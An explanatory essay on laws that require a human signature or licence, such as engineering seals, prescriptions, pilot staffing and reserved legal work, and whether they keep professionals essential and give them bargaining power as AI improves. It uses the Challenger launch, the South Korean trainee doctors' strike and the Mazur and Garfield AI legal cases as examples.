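# Laws That Require a Human Signature, and Whether They Keep People Essential as AI Improves

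## What sign-off laws require, and when a signature gives its holder leverage

A sign-off mandate is a legal rule that makes an act invalid or unlawful unless a human, often a licensed one, performs it, approves it or takes responsibility for it. Such rules are older than computers and are common in ordinary life. An American pharmacist may not dispense most strong medicines without a prescription from a state-licensed prescriber. Courts generally do not let a manager argue a company's case in place of a lawyer. City building departments reject plans for a tall building if they lack an engineer's seal.

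Legislatures wrote most sign-off rules when only people could do the work. AI systems now draft contracts, read scans and compute tax returns, but the rules still apply. If they remain in place, physicians, lawyers, pilots and engineers may stay necessary even where software does the underlying work as well as they do, and they may keep some bargaining power as a result. Whether that happens depends on the kind of rule and the signer's position.

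### Five legal forms

The most familiar form of sign-off law is reserved work, meaning acts that only licensed or authorised people may lawfully do. Prescribing is the standard example. A state board grants the licence, scope-of-practice law sets which acts the holder may perform, and anyone who prescribes without a licence commits unauthorised practice, which a state can punish as a crime. The rule restricts who may prescribe, but it doesn't regulate how much thought they give the decision or whether a machine suggested the drug.

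Fixed-staffing rules require a certain number of people to be present. American aviation rules, for example, require at least two pilots on a scheduled airline flight, even when the autopilot does nearly all the flying.

Individual review lets a machine prepare decisions but requires a human to make each one. Health insurers in California may use software to process treatment requests, but only a licensed clinician may refuse one as medically unnecessary.

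Other signature requirements are formalities, such as the notarised deed. Before an American county will record the sale of a house, the seller ordinarily has to acknowledge the signature on the deed in front of a notary, who checks the seller's identity and willingness. The notary does not need to know whether the price is fair or the boundary is correct, because the requirement exists only for the ceremony and the record it leaves.

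Finally, some rules make a named person liable. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026), a study of which tasks AI takes over there, gives company audits as an example. AI can draft the numbers, but only a Chartered Accountant can certify the financial statements, because the legal and professional liability for a wrong certification is severe.

Statutes mix these forms. An engineer's seal is reserved work, and it also identifies whom the owner will sue if the building collapses. It still helps to distinguish the forms, because they protect different things.

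| Form | The public's safety | Someone to hold to account | The profession's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved work | Keeps untrained people away from the act | A board can revoke the licence | Limits the number of competitors |
| Fixed staffing | A second person can take over | Adds little | Sets the number of jobs directly |
| Individual review | Guards one patient or claimant against a careless refusal | Puts the reviewer's name on the file | Adds little if a review takes minutes |
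| Formality | Guards against fraud more than injury | Leaves a record of who signed | Brings a small fee for each act |
| Named liability | Works through the signer's fear of the consequences | This is its main purpose | Lets the signer charge for the risk |

Better software weakens some of these purposes more than others. Safety, the reason legislators usually give, is the most fragile. Once a machine errs less often than the licensed person, safety becomes an argument against the mandate, though the original argument may survive for a while where the human and the machine make different mistakes and each catches the other's. Accountability lasts longer because nobody can strike a program off a register or send it to prison. But a legislature could make the company that sells the program liable, and an injured patient might well prefer to sue a large company rather than a single doctor.

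Income is a profession's strongest reason to defend a sign-off law, though the law's preamble seldom mentions it. *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of American employers that covers about 830 occupations, lists paediatric surgeons and cardiologists as the two occupations with the highest average pay, at $502,050 and $454,940 a year. The average for all workers is $69,770. Long training and scarce skill explain part of that gap, so the figures do not show what the licence alone is worth.

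### How labour economists count a signature

Research on AI and jobs has begun to treat legal requirements of this sort as a separate reason why tasks stay with people. The most detailed recent treatment comes from Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*. They took 19,281 task descriptions from O\*NET, an American government database of occupations, and split them into 99,157 subtasks, each with a share of the task's time. Three language models then rated every subtask at four stages of the technology: older machine learning, chatbots, reasoning models and AI agents. The ratings gave *A*, the percentage of time that AI could save; *B*, the percentage of the task that AI could complete alone to a professional standard; and *C*, the percentage on which people keep an advantage. The exposure score of a task is the average

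*E* = [*A* + *B* + (100 − *C*)] / 3.

Dominski and colleagues give four reasons a person can keep the advantage over AI. The work may need a body in the room, a human relationship, or judgment that nobody can write down as rules. The fourth reason is "institutional authority", which covers tasks where "a human must own the decision and bear the consequences" even if AI does the underlying work. This category includes hard and soft constraints. Hard constraints come from law or regulation, such as requirements that a physician sign a diagnosis, an engineer stamp structural plans, an accountant certify statements, or a judge issue a ruling. Soft constraints come from custom, as when a congregation expects clergy to officiate or shareholders expect to hear the earnings from the chief executive.

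The worked example is a tax preparer's return. Gathering documents, computing the tax, entering data and reviewing the result take 80 percent of the preparer's time, and one of the models rated all of this as work AI agents could complete alone. Talking to the client, which takes 12 percent, and authorising the return for submission, which takes 8 percent, stayed with the person at every stage. With *A* at 55.1, *B* at 80 and *C* at 20, that model's exposure score for the task was 71.7 out of 100.

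But the signature's durability in this exercise is partly an assumption. Before the models rated anything, they read the researchers' description of AI agents, which said that agents cannot replace tasks that require professional licensure or legal authority. The researchers also acknowledged in the instructions that institutional advantages can shift if legal frameworks change, but told the models to judge by current rules. So the measure records which tasks the law reserves today and offers no evidence that the law will keep reserving them. The measure also doesn't isolate the law's effect. When Dominski and colleagues allowed for economic, regulatory and organisational obstacles, the average score at the agent stage fell from 55.4 to 43.6, but that drop of about 12 points combines the effects of software costs, unready employers and regulation.

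Constraints that come from custom rather than law can be strong in practice. *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025) reports interviews with legal experts, many of whom would not hand final legal writing to AI even if it produced good drafts, citing personal responsibility, ethics and risk. A few ruled out no use of AI as long as a human supervised it. Such customs can weaken without a vote as individual clients stop insisting on them. But no legislature can repeal them, and a client who insists on a human lawyer will keep paying for one whatever the law allows.

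### When a signature gives leverage

Leverage is the ability to win concessions by withholding something others need. A law can require a person without giving that person any leverage. India's Motor Vehicles Act of 1988 requires drivers to keep "effective control" of their vehicles, and *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* cites legal commentators who conclude that the Act in effect rules out fully driverless cars. Every taxi there must therefore have a driver, but individual drivers gain little leverage because taxi owners can quickly replace them.

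A signature gives leverage only if the signer is free to refuse. Notaries often are not, because some American states require them to serve anyone who makes a proper request. Employed professionals usually have the legal right to refuse but may lose their jobs if they use it. Signers also need time and information to decide whether to refuse. A clinician who sees a file for a few seconds has no basis for objecting, so their approval is a rubber stamp. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on where human judgment must sit in autonomous AI systems, places medical sign-off, judicial decisions and the release of safety-critical engineering in its top tier of human involvement. It adds that naming an accountable person is not enough, because the signer must also be able to exercise control. A signer who is liable but has no control has almost the opposite of leverage, a position the researcher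 Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

The signer must also be hard to replace, which is a demanding condition because a company needs only one willing signer. Suppose a company needs one signature on a doubtful document and can ask any of *N* qualified people, each of whom would refuse with probability *p*, independently of the others. The company fails only if they all refuse, which has probability *p* to the power *N*. If nine in ten people would refuse, a company that can ask ten people still gets its signature about 65 percent of the time, and one that can ask fifty gets it more than 99 percent of the time.

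Scope-of-practice rules also affect a signature's leverage, because they determine who can substitute for the signer. Nurse practitioners may prescribe in every American state, though some states require an agreement with a physician, so refusing to prescribe gives a physician less leverage than it once did. A bill before Congress would allow AI systems to prescribe. Workman (2026) points out in *Automating Licensed Professions* that, if it passed, one AI deployment could do the prescribing of many humans.

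If the fifty signers belong to a body that decides for all of them, the company cannot get around a refusal by asking another signer. How a profession is organised therefore matters as much as the wording of its licence, and scattered professionals with a strong legal monopoly may have less leverage than a union with weaker legal protection.

The remaining question is whether the people who make decisions need what the signer withholds, which depends on what happens when nobody signs. If pilots stay home, the airline loses money within hours and ministers hear from stranded passengers. If a reviewer at an insurance company sets a file aside and the rules let the insurer wait, the delay harms the patient, whom the reviewer was not trying to pressure.

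AI can make signers easier to replace even if the law requiring their signatures stays the same. In the tax preparer example, if software takes over 80 percent of the work, as in the model, one preparer can handle five times as many returns. If only the authorisation is left, one preparer can handle about twelve times as many. Unless demand for returns grows by as much, firms need fewer signers and have more to choose from, so each signer is easier to replace even though every return still needs a human signature. Rules that fix staffing levels limit this effect. An airline needs two pilots on every flight however little they do, so automation cannot spread one crew over five aircraft until the rule changes.

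The law may change. The AMERICA DRIVES Act, a 2025 bill that Workman describes, would override state laws that require a human driver in automated trucks on interstate routes. The circularity objection is that a profession cannot rely on its mandate for political power if it needs that power to keep the mandate.

### How many people hold a licence

In 2025, 21.6 percent of employed Americans held a licence, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. The agency defines a licence as a government credential that gives legal authority to work in an occupation, and it counts private certificates separately. The share was 71.3 percent among healthcare practitioners and technicians and 59.8 percent in legal occupations. These figures overstate the reach of sign-off mandates because they include many people,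 such as teachers, who are licensed to do a job but whose signature the law doesn't require.

The professions at the centre of the debate are much smaller. The Federation of State Medical Boards' *FSMB Census of Licensed Physicians in the United States, 2024* (2025) found 1,082,187 physicians with active licences. The ABA Journal's *Number of US lawyers increases for first time since 2020* (2025) gives the American Bar Association's figure of 1.37 million lawyers. For engineers, the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the licensed share of architecture and engineering occupations at 19.1 percent of 3.675 million workers, or about 700,000 people. That group includes architects and technicians and excludes engineers who have become managers, so it only roughly approximates the number of licensed engineers. Airline pilots are the smallest of the four professions, and a deliberately generous estimate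 of 200,000 is enough because their exact number hardly affects the total.

Together, the four professions have about 3.35 million people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 273.7 million Americans aged 16 and over outside the armed forces and institutions such as prisons, of whom 41.3 million hold a licence of some kind. The four professions make up about 1.2 percent of that population and 8 percent of licence holders. Even if every one of their mandates held and gave its holders real leverage, roughly 99 in 100 adults would get no leverage from them.

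Licences are also scarce in the occupations where AI has advanced fastest. Dominski and colleagues found that exposure to AI rose most for computer programmers, with database administrators and miscellaneous office support workers close behind. Only 6.4 percent of workers in computer and mathematical occupations and 8.9 percent in office and administrative support hold a licence. The same researchers found that the number of workers under 30 in exposed occupations fell between 2023 and 2026, mostly in office support and customer service, while employment of young workers in healthcare held up. Licensing may have helped healthcare workers, but this comparison can't establish that, because much of their work is physical and the exposure score already counts a legally required signature as a human advantage.

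## Engineers and doctors who withheld consent: the Challenger launch and the South Korean strike

Two well-known refusals tested how much leverage a signature gives. In January 1986 an engineer at Cape Canaveral refused to sign a recommendation to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and his supervisor signed it the same night. In February 2024 thousands of trainee doctors in South Korea left their hospitals to stop a government plan to admit more medical students, and the next government settled for about a third of the planned increase.

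### What an engineer's seal certifies

American engineers with a state licence, known as professional engineers, have a seal, which used to be an embossing stamp and is now often a digital mark. Cities and state agencies require it on the plans for most large buildings, bridges and water systems. Engineers who seal a drawing declare that they were in responsible charge of the work, though they need not have drawn every line.

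*Responsible Charge*, a position statement of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision of the engineering. The definition comes from a model law written by NCEES, the national council of state licensing boards. NSPE adds that an engineer who only reviews finished drawings, without helping to prepare them, does not meet it. The Alabama Administrative Code also includes legal responsibility in the term and requires the engineer to have made the technical decisions in the design. *Direct Supervision of Work*, a rule in the Nebraska Administrative Code, requires supervising engineers to have and use the authority to change, reject or approve the work at every stage, so an engineer without the power to reject a drawing cannot lawfully seal it.

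States can change how many engineers are available to sign. Until May 2024, an engineer in North Carolina could take responsible charge only of work by employees, according to North Carolina Construction News' *Law*. The state then widened the rule, so firms there have more engineers they can ask to sign.

Most American engineers never need a seal. State licensing laws commonly exempt people who work for a manufacturer on its own products, and many exempt federal employees. So the designers of cars, phones and jet engines can work without a licence, while the manufacturer is responsible for defects and, in some industries, a federal agency certifies the product. The exemption helps explain why fewer than one in five workers in architecture and engineering hold a licence. It also means that design software for machine parts is not subject to this kind of sign-off requirement, which mainly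 protects engineers who design buildings and public works.

### Sealing designs that AI produced

Licensing boards have mostly applied the old definition to AI without changing their rules. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) reproduces a position that NCEES adopted in 2025. Under that position, licensed engineers remain responsible for decisions, must check AI output independently and must not use AI to practise outside their competence. The board told licensees in a covering letter that none of this was yet law or rule in Idaho.

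The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) asked for more in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*. It told engineers to control the data that go into an AI model, supervise the work while it is in progress and keep detailed records. They must also be able to reproduce the output without any AI program.

These requirements limit how far AI can reduce the number of signers. An engineer who has to follow each design as it develops cannot speed up nearly as much as a tax preparer who only authorises returns. But requiring engineers to be able to reproduce a result tests their competence, and a firm could meet that requirement with an engineer who never reruns a calculation. Much depends on enforcement, and boards usually learn of violations through complaints.

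The reproduction test may not last either. If software starts to find structurally sound designs that no engineer could have derived unaided, engineers who follow the guideline will have to reject them, and their clients will press the board to drop it.

The professional societies largely agree with the boards. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2024) holds that AI cannot replace the judgment of a licensed engineer. NCSEA's *Professional Practice* says structural engineers must validate every output, whether it came from AI, an intern or ordinary software. HPAC Engineering's *ACEC Research* (2026) reports the same view from the American Council of Engineering Companies, which represents firms. NSPE wants to extend engineering licensure standards to people who design, deploy or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety. All these groups speak for engineers or their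 employers, so their statements are better evidence of what the profession wants than of what legislatures will keep.

A sealed drawing then goes to a city plan reviewer, who compares it with the building code and can send it back. Software has begun to do part of this job. In 2025 California's governor announced that Los Angeles would use an AI tool from the company Archistar to check plans for homes being rebuilt after the January wildfires. Engineers still seal the drawings, but the tool gives the city reviewer less to do. California's engineering board, BPELSG (2026), put several related bills on its July agenda, including one on faster approval of retailers' building plans and one on AI safety at utilities.

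Some firms fake the signature. In a case that the State of Oklahoma published, the licensing board held a hearing in January 2026 and found that a firm had passed off plans as the product of lawful responsible charge. The former employee whose name the firm had used told the board that he had neither prepared nor authorised the plans. The chief executive of NCEES wrote in its *Licensure Exchange* (2026) that fraudulent seals are a growing problem.

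An engineer's seal also depends on a licensing board, and Alaska nearly lost its board in 2026. On 18 June, less than two weeks before the board was due to expire, the governor vetoed a bill to renew it. Legislators overrode the veto the next day by 45 votes to 15. The president of NCEES, who had sat on the Alaska board, attributes the override to one question: who would design the state's gas projects, and who would answer for their safety? AI played no part in her account. The governor's earlier objections concerned issues such as wastewater design and the addition of interior designers to the board.

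### The night before the Challenger launch

Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters in segments in Utah, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments against hot gas. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the contract. A NASA directive required each contractor to certify in writing that its hardware was ready to fly. No licensing statute required anyone's signature before a launch. On 9 January 1986, Joseph Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for booster programs, signed the certificate for Challenger's boosters, which did not mention the O-rings.

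According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by William Rogers, Thiokol engineers in Utah learned on the afternoon of 27 January that temperatures at the launch pad would fall far below freezing overnight. They telephoned Allan McDonald, who directed the booster motor project and was representing the company at Cape Canaveral. He testified that he asked them to recommend a minimum launch temperature and told them that engineers, not program managers, should make the decision.

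The engineers presented their case to NASA by telephone at about 8:45 that evening. In January 1985 a shuttle had flown with O-rings at 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 Celsius), the coldest so far, and more soot had leaked past the first ring than on any other flight. Cold made the rubber stiff and slow to seal. The forecast for the new launch time was 26 degrees. Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53. The data weren't conclusive, because a booster that flew at 75 degrees had leaked too. When someone asked Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers most worried about the seals, to put numbers on his concern, he said he couldn't.

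Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, asked Kilminster for his recommendation. Kilminster replied that he could not recommend launch against his engineers' advice. George Hardy, a senior official at Marshall, said the engineers' recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch over the contractor's objection, so Thiokol had leverage in withholding its consent.

Thiokol's side then asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, said the company needed a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided among themselves. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to prove its boosters were ready, but that on this evening "the roles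 kind of switched" and his side tried to prove that the motor would fail, which it could not do.

At about 11 o'clock Kilminster read out the reasons for launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the line spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing. McDonald testified to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he had expected to sign it himself, as the company's senior man at the Cape, and that he told Mulloy across the table that he wouldn't. Kilminster signed it in Utah instead and faxed it at about 11:45.

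Witnesses disagreed about how much the refusal had mattered. Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald's signature, and that one would have been unusual because Kilminster signed all the readiness papers. McDonald denied that his supervisor had overruled him. He said he had chosen not to sign because the engineers who knew the data best should make the recommendation. An unnamed source quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1986) gave the refusal more weight, saying that McDonald had the power to sign the consent form and that Thiokol sent one only after he refused. On any of these accounts, the refusal delayed NASA by no more than the wait for a fax.

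McDonald kept objecting after the call. He told the NASA managers that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why they had launched in such cold, and he raised the ice on the pad and the storm where ships were to recover the boosters. They promised to pass his concerns on, but the dispute over the O-rings never reached the launch director or the two senior officials above Marshall in the chain of approval. William Lucas, Marshall's director, did hear of it at about 5 a.m. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reports that he relied on the document signed by Kilminster, a Thiokol vice president. That signature had given him a reason to think that the company had settled its doubts. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off later that morning, and all seven people aboard died.

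McDonald's signature was replaceable because the power to stop the launch belonged to Thiokol as a company. Hardy had promised to respect the contractor's objection, but four managers decided whether Thiokol objected. The earlier calculation assumed that signers decide independently, so it overstates their power in a case like this. Kilminster had refused to recommend launch earlier that evening, but his refusal rested on Lund's. When Mason got Lund to change his position, Kilminster changed his too and signed the recommendation for NASA.

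A legal rule like responsible charge would have made the signature harder to replace. Kilminster could not have sealed the recommendation unless he had directed the engineering behind it, so only Lund or the engineers who opposed the launch could have signed. But Lund changed his mind and supported the launch, so the rule might not have prevented it either.

Professional duties might have mattered more than the seal. According to NCDOT's *Ethics Program 2026* (2026), a course by North Carolina's transportation department, engineers there must notify the people affected and the regulators when someone overrules their judgment and the public is in danger. Boisjoly told the commission that he had had his say and that management was entitled to decide. If he or McDonald had been required to go further, one of them might have reached the launch director, who testified that he would not have launched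 at that temperature if he had known.

Refusal also had a personal cost. Thiokol took away McDonald's responsibilities after he testified and restored them after members of Congress objected.

### The trainee doctors' walkout

South Korean trainee doctors refused collectively, by going on strike. On 6 February 2024 the government of President Yoon Suk Yeol announced that it would raise the annual cap on medical school admissions, then 3,058, by 2,000 from 2025, aiming to add up to 10,000 doctors by 2035. The Independent's *South Korea will boost medical school admissions to tackle physician shortage* reports that doctors' groups said the schools could not teach so many students and that care would suffer, while critics accused the doctors of protecting their future incomes in a country short of physicians.

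Interns and residents began to resign about two weeks later, and by early March nearly 12,000 of roughly 13,000 had left. They made up less than a tenth of the country's doctors but a third or more of the medical staff in some of the largest hospitals, which depended on them to cover nights and emergencies. Hospitals postponed operations and turned patients away. Senior doctors and nurses kept much of the system running, and The Independent describes the disruption as modest.

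The government responded with its powers over licensed doctors. It ordered the trainees back to work under the Medical Service Act, with a deadline of 29 February. In March it began proceedings to suspend, for at least three months, the licences of those who stayed away, and warned that they could be prosecuted and imprisoned for up to three years. It did suspend two leaders of the Korean Medical Association, the main doctors' organisation, for three months. One of them, Kim Taek-woo, later became the association's president.

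Few trainees went back. The government never carried out the mass suspensions, and in July 2024 it dropped them even for doctors who had not returned. Suspending 12,000 doctors would have prolonged the shortage the government was trying to end. By that July it had also cut the 2025 increase in medical school places to about 1,500.

Yoon tried force again when he declared martial law on 3 December 2024, ordering striking medical staff to return to work within 48 hours or be punished. The National Assembly voted the decree down within hours and impeached him that month, and he lost office in April 2025. The cap went back to 3,058 for 2026, and most of the trainees had returned by the autumn of 2025.

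Nurses gained from the dispute. Experienced nurses known as physician assistants had long done some of the doctors' work in Korean hospitals without a clear legal basis. Weeks into the walkout, the government let hospitals assign them more of it under a pilot scheme. In August 2024 the National Assembly passed a Nursing Act that legalized their role, effective June 2025. President Yoon had vetoed an earlier nursing bill in 2023, after doctors campaigned against it.

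The new government reset the medical school quota in February 2026. Korea JoongAng Daily's *As gov't sets med school quota hike for coming years* (2026) reports that an official committee had forecast a shortage of 5,704 to 11,136 doctors by 2040, down from an earlier estimate of up to 18,700. The ministry first proposed about 580 extra places for 2027, which angered doctors and patient groups, and the final figure was 490. Kim Taek-woo walked out of the meeting before the vote.

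| Year of entry | Extra places in Yoon's 2024 plan | Extra places allowed or now planned |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2,000 | about 1,500 |
| 2026 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 2027 | 2,000 | 490 |
| 2028 | 2,000 | 613 |
| 2029 | 2,000 | 613 |
| 2030 | none set | 813 |
| 2031 | none set | 813 |

Over the five years of the original plan, medical schools will have taken about 3,200 extra students instead of 10,000. Every added student must work in their region for ten years after graduating, according to Korea JoongAng Daily, and schools in Seoul get none of the increase, according to The Korea Herald's *Education Ministry notifies universities of expanded medical school quotas for 2027-2031*. Medical schools in the regions will fill nearly seven in ten of their places with local students in 2027 (Kim, 2026, *Regional medical schools to reserve 7 in 10 seats for local students*). In November 2026 the government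 chose Sunchon and Gyeongkuk universities for new medical schools, which Lee (2026), in *Korea to establish 2 new regional medical schools by 2030*, describes as part of the same regional effort.

### Whether the licence helped the doctors or the state

The doctors' supporters can point to the table. The law barred hospitals from replacing the trainees with unlicensed people, and a new doctor needs six years of medical school. The cap on medical school places that the doctors were defending had also kept their numbers low. They acted together, and a shorter strike in 2020 had already made an earlier government shelve a plan to add 400 places a year.

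It is less clear how much of the later retreat the doctors won. While Yoon was in power, the walkout forced him to cut about 500 of the 2,000 places in the first year and to drop the suspensions. The larger retreat came after he had lost power for reasons that had little to do with medicine, and his successors wanted the dispute over.

The other reading is that a licence gives the state power over its holder, because the state issues it and can suspend it. A factory worker who loses a job by striking can look for the same work elsewhere, but a doctor whose licence is suspended cannot practise anywhere in the country. Governments can also take away the choice to refuse, as in Utah, where physicians cannot opt out of the state's scheme for AI prescription renewals. In South Korea, the threat of suspension worked against two leaders but failed against 12,000 trainees, because the government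 needed the trainees.

AI could reduce that need. Yoon's government had to rely on nurses to fill part of the gap, and had to legalise their work to do so. A government with software able to read scans, write up notes and manage routine prescriptions would have had another substitute, and could have suspended more doctors with less harm to patients. It would still have needed people for surgery and for physical work on the wards.

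A shortage of licensed workers gives them more bargaining power, but it also strengthens the case against their monopoly. In 2026 the director of Oregon's land surveyors' association told NCEES that when licensed surveyors are scarce, projects stall and the argument against licensing gains ground. South Korean doctors kept most of the limit on new doctors, at least until 2031, but a permanent law opened part of their reserved work to nurses. Students admitted to the extra medical school places will also owe the state ten years of service, which leaves them less free to walk out.

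## Lawyers: work reserved to licensed people in courts and law firms

Thiokol could replace McDonald's signature partly because no licensing law covered it, but lawyers' work is covered by such laws. In both England and the United States, running someone else's court case without authority can be a crime. But the law reserves less of lawyers' daily work for licensed people than the public tends to assume, and in 2026 the English Court of Appeal made even the reserved work easier to delegate.

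### What the law reserves

The Legal Services Act 2007 lists six reserved activities for England and Wales: appearing for someone in court, conducting litigation, preparing certain property documents, applying for probate, notarial acts and administering oaths. Ordinary legal advice is not reserved, so anyone may sell it if they don't pretend to be a solicitor. The legal scholar Stephen Mayson, quoted by Stephen Nelson in the New Law Journal, considers the six historical anachronisms that often came out of political bartering. That makes the list hard to defend on grounds of safety, since bad advice can hurt a client as much as a badly served claim form.

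American states reserve more work to lawyers. Each state defines the practice of law, usually through its highest court, and the definitions commonly cover advising someone on their particular legal problem and drafting legal documents for others, as well as advocacy. Lawyers may still delegate work to staff they supervise, and people may do their own legal work. A company can therefore use AI software to draft its own contracts without breaking these rules, though it generally still needs a lawyer in court.

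Legislatures can quickly reduce the work reserved to lawyers. In January 1999 a federal judge in Texas banned Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that produced wills and contracts, as unauthorised practice of law. Within months the Texas legislature had excluded such software from its definition of legal practice, as long as the seller states clearly that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice.

### What a lawyer vouches for by signing

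In American federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every pleading and written motion, or the party to sign if they have no lawyer. By filing the paper, the signer certifies after a reasonable inquiry that it has no improper purpose such as delay, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims, and that the factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will. An honest mistake is no defence if the inquiry was careless. Judges may impose only the penalty needed to deter a repetition, and the signer's firm ordinarily shares responsibility for it.

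The duty of candour comes from the states' rules of professional conduct. A lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court, and must correct an earlier one that turns out to be false.

Neither duty depends on who wrote the document. A lawyer may sign a draft by a paralegal or a chatbot, but the Supreme Court held in 1989 that the signer cannot pass responsibility under Rule 11 to anyone else.

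### Mazur: who conducts a case

In the leading English case, the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys hired a second firm, Goldsmith Bowers, to sue two former clients, Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart, for unpaid fees. Peter Middleton, Goldsmith Bowers's head of commercial litigation, signed the particulars of claim, the document that sets out the claimant's case, although he had no practising certificate.

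The clients objected, and the court halted the case. According to Mondaq's *Court Of Appeal Confirms Unauthorised Individuals Can Lawfully Perform Tasks*, Goldsmith Bowers then replaced Middleton with a solicitor and reported itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales. The SRA replied by letter that Middleton had been entitled to rely on his firm's authorisation. Relying on that letter, the judge let the case resume and ordered the clients to pay costs.

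They appealed, and in September 2025 Mr Justice Sheldon ruled in their favour in the High Court. He held that working for an authorised firm did not authorise its employees to conduct litigation. Unqualified staff could support a solicitor who conducted litigation but could not conduct it themselves, even under supervision. By then the SRA had changed sides and argued for this stricter reading, as did the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body. The ruling alarmed firms that bring large numbers of small claims, because they rely on paralegals to keep costs down. The law firm CMS warned that software acting in place of such staff might also stray into reserved work.

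The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives, whose members qualify by a different route from solicitors, appealed, and on 31 March 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling. The court based its decision on the statutory phrase "carry on the conduct of litigation". Its public summary, *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), explains that "conduct of litigation" refers to the tasks, while "carry on" refers to directing them and taking responsibility for them. If a paralegal issues a claim on a solicitor's behalf, the solicitor is carrying on the litigation. Solicitors had delegated in this way since at least the nineteenth century, and the judges found no sign that Parliament had meant to stop them.

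Delegation still requires real control. Lady Justice Andrews said the test is whether the unqualified person is really acting on behalf of the authorised one. If not, someone is committing an offence, and Civil Litigation Brief's *Mazur Matters 58* (2026) warns that both may be. But the amount of control can be small in routine matters, where the court accepted that a solicitor might hold regular meetings and check a sample of the work. Solicitors Journal's *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* gives standard debt claims as the court's example, and notes that the judges rejected the Law Society's argument that a solicitor must approve every step beforehand.

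The judges also listed seven kinds of work that probably fall outside the reserved activity, including work before a claim starts, legal advice, letters to the other side, gathering evidence and instructing experts. The list also includes signing the statement of truth on a claim, so part of what Middleton did may never have been reserved. It carries less weight than the rest of the decision because the parties largely agreed on it and nobody argued against it.

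### Delegating to software instead of staff

Mazur concerned human staff, so applying it to software is an inference. If a person with no legal qualification may do any of the tasks as long as a solicitor directs the work and answers for it, the law does not depend on the skill or status of whoever does them. It would be odd if a solicitor could delegate drafting a claim form to a school leaver but not to a program that drafts it better.

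Unlike software, though, a paralegal can notice that a file looks wrong and refuse to go on, and has reason to fear a criminal conviction. Akber Datoo, who sits on the Law Society's council and runs a legal technology company, points out that the 2007 Act does not distinguish between software that a lawyer uses as a tool and software that in substance runs part of the case. If a system picks the next procedural step, writes the pleading and triggers the filing while a solicitor glances at the result, Datoo doubts that the solicitor is conducting the litigation. He compares the solicitor's role to a fuse, the part of a circuit built to fail, which is the same position that Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

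The SRA had to decide what proper supervision means, and rewrote its guidance in June 2026. Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* reports that the guidance grew from nine pages to 24. The SRA's *Effective supervision* lets solicitors delegate through a standing process, with clear instructions and a requirement to pass unusual problems upwards. For standardised, low-risk work, a supervisor may see only a small sample of files, which must include some that the junior did not choose. The SRA would not accept supervision by a solicitor who had her own caseload and looked at the work of ten paralegals only every few months.

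Only a short passage of the guidance deals with AI. Output needs "appropriate human review", and an authorised individual must keep ultimate responsibility. The SRA does not say whether sampling is enough when a program did the work, and the answer will largely determine how many solicitors an automated firm needs. In an invented example elsewhere in the guidance, a team of paralegals keeps using a template after the standard lease has changed, their supervising partner checks nothing, and clients get wrong advice for more than five years. The regulator might be cautious about AI because a program could make the same mistake on far more files before anyone sampled an affected one.

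### Garfield AI and who answers for it

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) in England authorised Garfield AI, a firm registered as Garfield.Law, which uses a language model to help small businesses recover unpaid debts in the small claims court. Under limits that the SRA imposed or accepted, the system may not propose case law, which language models are prone to invent, and it takes a step only when the client approves. Named solicitors are professionally liable for all of the system's output and for anything that goes wrong, even though they need not have seen the steps the client approved.

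In May 2026 Garfield won its first trial, for Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance consultant owed £7,000 by a hospitality business. Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026) reports that the software handled document disclosure, witness statements and trial preparation. A human barrister, Dominic Li, presented the case in a three-hour hearing at Wandsworth County Court. Taquidir paid Garfield about £400 and also defeated a counterclaim, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court*.

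The founders call this the first trial that an AI lawyer has won against human opposition, but it is a single small case, and a barrister argued it. The firm's record also does not yet show that it needs far fewer lawyers. By its own count, Garfield had processed more than 600 claims by June 2026 and recovered about £500,000. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* put its staff at around 15 in 2025, including four solicitors and a barrister. If those numbers held, that is about 120 claims per lawyer in a year, which a busy debt-recovery paralegal could match. A young firm with few customers and extra checks at launch would have a similar caseload even if its software could handle many times more claims.

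Garfield may also have taken little work from lawyers. The winner of an English small claim usually cannot recover legal fees from the loser, so many people with a claim of this size go without a solicitor or drop it. In Taquidir's case, the automated claim created work for lawyers, because the defendant hired a solicitor and a barrister and Garfield hired Li.

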